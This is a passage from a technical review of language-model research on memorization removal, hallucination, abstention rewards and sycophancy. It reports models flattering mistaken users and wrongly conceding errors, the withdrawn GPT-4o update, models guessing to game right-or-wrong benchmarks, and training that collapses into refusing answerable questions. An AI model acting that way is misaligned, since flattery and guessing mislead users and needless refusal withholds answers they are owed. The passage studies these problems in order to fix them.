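This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages, so the model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model even before deletion. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained. The general neurons had learned while the memorization neurons were active and had come to depend on their output.

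Ghosal and colleagues then let every passage train the general neurons, which made up 70% of the total in their small-scale tests. The other 30% were "sinks". Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same selection of sinks every time the passage appears, while the other sinks stay off.

The design relies on the fact that many texts reinforce general patterns, whereas what a model learns about one passage tends to fade as it trains on others. In an ordinary model, each repetition of the passage restores the faded memory throughout the network. A passage's sinks are mostly off while the model trains on other text, so the memory can build up in them, and the general neurons have less left to learn from each repetition. The general neurons also do not come to depend on any given sink, because it is usually off.

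In a small test with 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, an ordinary model's loss on those stories fell almost to zero. A model with its sinks removed had about two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories, and it predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models also predicted new stories better than models trained on deduplicated data, in which each story appeared only once.

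Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than copied text, and they have not tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories. A developer would also need to recognize repeats of a passage to give them the same identifier. The method still worked when 10% of identifiers were wrong, but much less well when half were.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced. Retraining without those examples achieves this exactly but takes a lot of compute. Xiong and colleagues report that approximate methods can use over 100,000 times less compute, though these methods don't guarantee that the memorized text is gone. Some train the model to have a higher loss on the unwanted text, while others delete the neurons that seem to store it.

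*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) studied which images are hard to unlearn in image classifiers. Images with low memorization scores were easy. Even doing nothing worked well for them, because a model trained without such an image would label it the same way. Most methods did worse on highly memorized images. They also did worse when the model represented the unwanted images similarly to the images it was supposed to keep, since changing its answer for one image then affects its answers for similar ones.

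Ghosal and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They compared ordinary stories with random strings of tokens, both repeated often enough for the model to memorize them. One method of finding and deleting the responsible neurons removed the random strings effectively, but it worked poorly on the stories and damaged the model more. In a simplified model, they proved that training tends to store natural text using general-purpose features the network already has. A memorized book chapter may therefore be harder to remove cleanly than a memorized random password.

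Developers can also train a model to prefer paraphrase. ParaPO, which Xiong and colleagues describe, finds passages that a model has memorized, has another model summarize them, and then applies DPO with the summary as the preferred answer. This reduced unwanted copying and preserved deliberate quotation, but it slightly lowered scores in math, knowledge and reasoning.

### Editing weights by loss curvature

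Most unlearning methods need a list of what to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorized text without such a list by looking at how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The loss has high curvature in directions where it rises steeply and is flat in directions where it hardly changes.

The loss on a single memorized passage is often sharply curved, because a slight change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But each passage has its own directions in weight space along which the loss is sensitive. Averaging the loss over many texts mostly flattens these directions, while directions that many texts rely on remain curved. The directions that are flat on average should therefore contain much of the material specific to single passages.

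To find them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W they recorded the signals going in and the gradients at the output, then computed the main directions (eigenvectors) of each. If the input directions are v_j with strengths μ_j, and the gradient directions are u_i with strengths λ_i, then

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

Each component of this sum has an estimated curvature of λ_i μ_j. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They used some memorized passages to choose those layers.

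They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. The original model recited the test passages almost perfectly, and neither method had trained on the historical quotations.

| Test (%) | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
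| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant article provided | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (math) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

On a wider set of tests, the model's scores after the curvature edit were 95–106% of the original in logical reasoning and 93–99% when it could consult a text containing the answer. They were only 74–86% of the original when the model had to recall facts and 66–74% in math.

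In one math problem, the edited model reasoned as the original model did and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit hardly affected recall of common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds of facts only roughly by frequency, using results from a related model with different training data.

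The two methods raised the log loss on ordinary text by similar amounts, about 0.18 nats for the curvature edit and 0.21 for BalancedSubnet, but BalancedSubnet preserved far more of the model's math and factual recall. However, it failed to remove most of the historical quotations, and when it did block a passage, the model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated over and over.

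Merullo and colleagues aren't sure why arithmetic got worse. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses for few other texts and that therefore look flat on average. They also caution that the deleted memorized text may return with further training.

Removing memorized material can improve a model if the material was wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were random. Their edit cut its recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

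### Filters on the output

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Xiong and colleagues describe MemFree decoding, which stores the short token sequences found in the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact index that quickly shows whether an item is probably in a set. The system checks the text against this index as the model generates it and blocks sequences that match.

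Since the weights stay the same, the model keeps its knowledge and its ability to do arithmetic. The removal mainly affects people who want exact text. Zhang and Emami (2026) point out in *Memory Dial* that some text needs to be reproduced faithfully, including scripture, standard legal clauses and dosage instructions.

The filter misses near copies because a small change breaks the match. It also cannot stop a model from revealing a private fact in different words, and it requires access to the training data. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter.

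Activation steering adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes. Xiong and colleagues report that one version reduced memorization by up to 60% with little loss of performance, though the results depended heavily on which layer was adjusted and how strongly.

### Passages and rare facts

A model loses relatively little when it is prevented from reproducing long verbatim passages. A copy of 256 tokens requires 256 correct predictions in a row, and the goldfish loss or a filter only has to disrupt a few of them. A fact, however, may depend on one or two tokens, and people can ask about it in many ways, so a method has to weaken the association itself to make the model forget it.

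Differential privacy and the curvature edit do weaken such associations. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single sequence, and the curvature edit removes components that few texts use. Both methods therefore tend to remove facts that occur once along with passages that occur once.

The overlap is not complete, since BalancedSubnet removed most passages of the kind it was trained on with little loss of factual recall. But it did not generalize well to other memorized text. Neither method in that comparison removed a wide range of passages while preserving rare facts.

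Zhang and Emami's own experiments offer some evidence that memorization and general ability can vary separately. They trained six models with a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) × ordinary log loss + α × log loss on sharpened probabilities

Sharpening exaggerates the differences between the model's probabilities, and a higher α pushes the model harder to memorize. For each of five benchmarks, Zhang and Emami added 50 questions with answers to the training data and held out 950 others. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the added questions rose with α, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. For the smallest model, accuracy on held-out science questions fell from 43.6% to 43.1%. The main side effect was more repetitive answers.

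Zhang and Emami's results suggest that extra memorization brings little benefit, but they don't show that a model could lose its ordinary memorization without harm. Zhang and Emami only increased memorization above its normal level and never reduced it. The results are also consistent with Feldman's theory, which predicts a benefit only for new cases that resemble the memorized ones, because few of the other 950 questions would closely resemble the 50 added ones.

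Memorization Sinks is a more direct test because Ghosal and colleagues removed memorized text and found little or no loss in how well the model predicted new text. But the text they removed was simple children's stories, which contain few of the rare facts that the curvature edit damaged.

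## Why does a calibrated model state falsehoods, and what does abstaining cost?

Ordinary base models, like the privately trained ones, tend to state a wrong fact when they have not learned the right one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a well-calibrated base model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in text, must produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

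One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that composes whole sentences from the same probabilities will describe lunches that never happened. A model lowers its log loss by spreading probability over many such sentences, because new text will contain some of them and the training data don't show which.

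### Facts that appear only once

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact of this kind, and the model writes without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (two small terms)

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to facts increases. Miscalibration here is measured over whole statements rather than individual tokens. For example, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, has well-calibrated token probabilities but writes mostly gibberish.

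Facts seen once matter because they show how much the training data leave out. If we remove a random example from the training set, the chance that its fact no longer appears equals the share of facts seen once. The next sentence from the same source has about the same chance of stating a fact that is new to the model. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. It can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods of the same form, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. This last step assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

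The size of the bound depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But authors, indexes and institutional web pages repeat article titles, and sums follow rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references or get sums wrong. Such errors must have another cause, perhaps a limited capacity to store titles, and a better model could stop making them without becoming a worse estimator.

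### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result in their 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a valid statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

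error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misjudgment rate is how often it is wrong when used to classify statements as valid or invalid. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that it classifies as valid and the same share for real text.

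The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistakes, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates these errors at least as often as they turn up in a random draw of errors. It assigns each rejected valid statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these statements get at most |V|/|E|. If they make up a larger share of real text than that, a calibrated model must still give that larger share to statements the judge rejects, and the excess can only go to errors.

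Training on log loss keeps δ small for the same reason that it tends to produce calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the initial rate at which the loss would change if a developer multiplied every probability above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1.

A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has never seen the date cannot judge a proposed one better than chance, so its misjudgment rate is near one half and its error rate near 1. For a whole collection of such facts, the bound becomes

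error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that are singletons, here people whose birthday appears exactly once. With s = 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.9, and the bound is empty.

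The general inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes text in chunks such as "SEE" instead of letters, so it is bad at both judging and producing letter counts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spells out the word and finds one D. A better model removes this kind of error, but no model can work out a random date that isn't in its data.

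### Models that escape the bound

A model can avoid errors without perfectly matching error-free text. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites training documents chosen at random. The inequality allows for both because their δ is large. The reciting model gives new statements no probability, so if 20% of real statements are new, its δ is about 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues add a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and declines everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. They also expect accuracy never to reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

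The result therefore concerns calibrated learners with limited data. It also makes the simplifying assumption that the answers are random and independent of each other. A question about a real person often contains clues, such as a name that suggests a country or a decade, and a model that uses them will guess right more often than the theorem allows. Errors in real training text make it guess right less often.

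Base models seldom abstain because people who write about someone's birthday seldom say they don't know the date. Suppose the text always gives a date and the model knows nothing about the person. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a log loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If post-training moves 90% of that probability to "I don't know", the loss rises by 2.3 nats to ln 3,650, or 8.2 nats. The model now predicts this passage less well, although it had no knowledge of the birthday to lose. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 fit this account, because the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward. Kalai and Vempala interpret this change as a consequence of reducing hallucinations, although their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

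Reciting and abstaining both avoid errors by giving up breadth, the range of valid things a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues relate their theorem to work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), who study this trade-off without reference to specific facts such as birthdays. Both papers prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These theorems concern what is possible in principle, so how much breadth a real model gives up for a given reduction in errors has to be measured.

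### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests of language models penalize abstaining. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else ranks the second model higher, 64 to 60, although it made 36 false statements and the first made none. Kalai and colleagues note that under such a rule abstaining is never the best response, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

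"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which admitting ignorance may still score below an answer with some invented details. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to select ones that guess when they don't know the answer.

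Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score of answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

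| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties. Researchers had also tried them on language models, mostly in specialized hallucination tests and without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in each question and built into the mainstream benchmarks. One model can then score best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the size of the penalty.

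### Rewards for declining

The same scoring can serve as a training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. It used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When a group contains only wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty, the three-way reward favors the admissions, whereas a right-or-wrong reward scores every answer the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

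These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four question-answering benchmarks:

| Setting | Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory | Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With retrieved documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With retrieved documents | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
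| With retrieved documents | Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated refusals, as expected from the argument about grading. Compared with that reward, the three-way reward reduced accuracy by 5.7 points when answering from memory and 7.8 points with documents, but it also reduced wrong answers by 43 and 29 points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost about 10 points of accuracy in both settings. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen's correct answers from memory fell from 7.9% before training to 3.6% after, and its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

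Some of the lost accuracy follows from the reward itself. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the threshold for answering is 50%, it should decline them all, which gives up 40 correct answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. The training method also affects how much accuracy is lost. Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models to say "I don't know" to every training question that they had failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. Qwen then answered 9.8% of questions correctly from memory and 11.3% wrongly, compared with 18.6% and 12.9% under the three-way reward, so fine-tuning left it with about half as many correct answers and only slightly fewer wrong ones.

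### Withheld answers and lost knowledge

If a model gives fewer correct answers after training, it may have lost knowledge, or it may be abstaining on questions it could still answer correctly. Researchers can tell which by instructing it to give its best guess and comparing this forced-answer accuracy before and after training.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B using another language model to compare each response with documents from the web. The reward is 1 if that model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. On reward alone, refusing everything would be the best policy, since an answer always carries some risk. The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Under the ideal solution to the combined objective, the probability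 of every response with a reward of 1 rises by the same factor, so correct answers and refusals keep their original proportions while wrong answers become less likely. The model therefore keeps answering questions it usually got right.

On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying obscurity, the results were as follows.

| Qwen3-8B on PopQA (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 8 | 55.2 |
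| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 |
| Correct | 20 | 18 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 |

The model withheld about 2 correct answers per 100 questions and gave 44 fewer wrong ones. Its forced-answer accuracy did not fall, so it lost none of the knowledge. Most of the answers it still gave were wrong, so it remained far from reliable. GPQA showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The model declined 27.5% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%, and its forced-answer accuracy went from 48.2% to 48.8%.

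The model's biographies give one measurement of the trade-off between validity and breadth in longer answers. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false.

Qwen3-8B's average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2, while the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a model dropped by more than 10% on any of the tests. Rewarding the percentage of supported claims instead of the absence of any contradiction lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. That model had learned to write vague, trivially true statements or to add correct but irrelevant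 facts. With the all-or-nothing contradiction reward, too small a KL penalty led to very short, uninformative answers.

### Collapse into refusal

Declining is easier to learn than answering, and training that rewards it can produce a model that declines almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. With no reward for declining, the model's accuracy was 49.3%. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly.

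This policy did not maximize the reward. Declining earned 0.05, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeded 5%, and the model could evidently have learned to succeed about half the time. But early in training, a search that takes many steps often fails, while a refusal earns its reward immediately. When every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal. A model in this state probably never learns the search skills either, so it would lose capability, beyond just withholding answers.

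Models that had first practiced on 5,000 worked examples did not collapse. For them, a higher reward for declining exchanged accuracy for precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct:

| Reward for declining | Accuracy (%) | Declined (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 74.7 |
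| Set for each question | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues measured how often an earlier version of the model solved each training question, and gave a smaller reward for declining the ones it could usually solve. They also reduced the reward whenever the model declined more often than expected. Precision was about the same as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but accuracy was 4 points higher, so about two-thirds of the accuracy lost under the fixed reward was avoidable.

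Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to error penalties in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They agree that a rational agent facing the threshold rule would answer exactly when it should. But a model that learns by small adjustments uses many of the same weights for all questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those it can solve.

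The KL penalty becomes too weak to pull the model back when the model almost never answers, which is when the penalty is needed. If the model answers with probability p, a small change in the log-odds of answering changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). The gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both contain this factor, so when p is 0.001, both are close to zero and the model barely changes.

In their experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to begin each response with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal. On 500 questions that the model could solve, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. Its accuracy when forced to answer the same questions stayed between 94% and 97%, so it could still solve them even though it refused nearly everything. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.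 In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

Wei and colleagues did not see this collapse with the same kind of reward. Che and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty of 1 was mild and the training questions were probably easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average. The second reason is uncertain for the runs without documents, because both models began with more wrong answers than right ones on all four benchmarks. Another difference is that Wei and colleagues' models could refuse in their own words at any point, which Che and colleagues have not tested.

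### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, so that the developer can apply a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model this way. If the answer is correct, let y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. The model reports a confidence q and receives the reward

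y − (q − y)²

The second term, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a true chance c of being correct and the model reports c, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong therefore does not increase the expected reward, even though predicting the failure would earn a perfect Brier score.

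Log loss would not work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, would score 0. The model would therefore earn more by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of success was below about 65%. Che and colleagues find a milder weakness in the Brier version. Because c² is flat at zero, the model has almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always fails, so they advise giving correctness more weight.

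Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy was 56.2% instead of 53.9%, and the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. The model had to answer every question, so these accuracies show almost no loss of capability. But a gap of 0.21 is still large, so a confidence threshold that works on familiar questions may be badly off on others.

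Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, works only if the model can follow it. An earlier attempt to train such a model produced one that behaved the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with four refusals and four wrong answers, for example, each wrong answer scores −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the refusals are at +1 and the wrong answers at −1 in both cases, so the threshold no longer affects the training signal. This was common because most groups in training contained only one or two distinct rewards.

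Without the division, the threshold affected learning, but the large penalties near t = 1 made training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all rewards at a given threshold by a common factor that shrinks as t approaches 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged. They phased the factor in because applying it fully from the start made the signal too weak.

As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the resulting 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At a threshold of 0, which effectively forces an answer, it got 57.4% of all the test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for accuracy. At 30 billion parameters, the model trained with thresholds got 64.1% right and the one trained only for accuracy got 64.0%.

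The method worked least well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, the larger model knew only about 8% of the answers. Training with thresholds made it decline more often, but the accuracy of its remaining answers was on average 37 percentage points below the requested level, almost exactly the same gap as without that training.

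## Why does training on human preferences produce sycophancy?

A developer with an answer key can reward a model for being right or for declining to answer. Most requests don't have one, so developers train on people's comparisons of answers instead, and people sometimes prefer the answer that agrees with a mistaken user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

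### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues investigated whether raters might be responsible for sycophancy by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, then fit a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

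Agreeing with a user is often correct, so this regression does not prove that raters like false agreement. Sharma and colleagues therefore collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed it. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

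The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time, though some of that margin may arise because the model scores explained answers higher. The test was also unusually hard, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

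Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three collections of human comparisons and separated justified agreement from unjustified. They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Difference in percentage points | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
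| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more generally. The datasets differ on whether raters prefer answers that agree with mistaken claims, so the bias depends on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to do.

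### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

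OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

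In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the new reward. It also reported that stored memories about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average, without further training.

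### How optimization amplifies agreement

Optimizing for a reward does not always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But they also used the same reward model for best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This reduced two of the three forms they measured.

Shapira and colleagues derived a condition that determines the direction. They first treat the reward as given. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The number β is the optimization strength, and a higher β lets the model move further from where it began. The ideal solution is

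π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward. Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training only reweights answers the model could already give.

Now let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers changes by

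Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z(x) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers, p is the share of them that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimization, the direction depends only on the reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones.

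Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 2. Each agreeing answer then gains a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, relative to a correction. The share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. The same reward gap gives these results for other starting points and strengths:

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
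|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |

A model that almost always corrects the user has few agreeing answers to amplify, so moderate optimization changes little.

Best-of-N selection works similarly. It multiplies an answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than that answer's. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Selection therefore increases agreement when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers.

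### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

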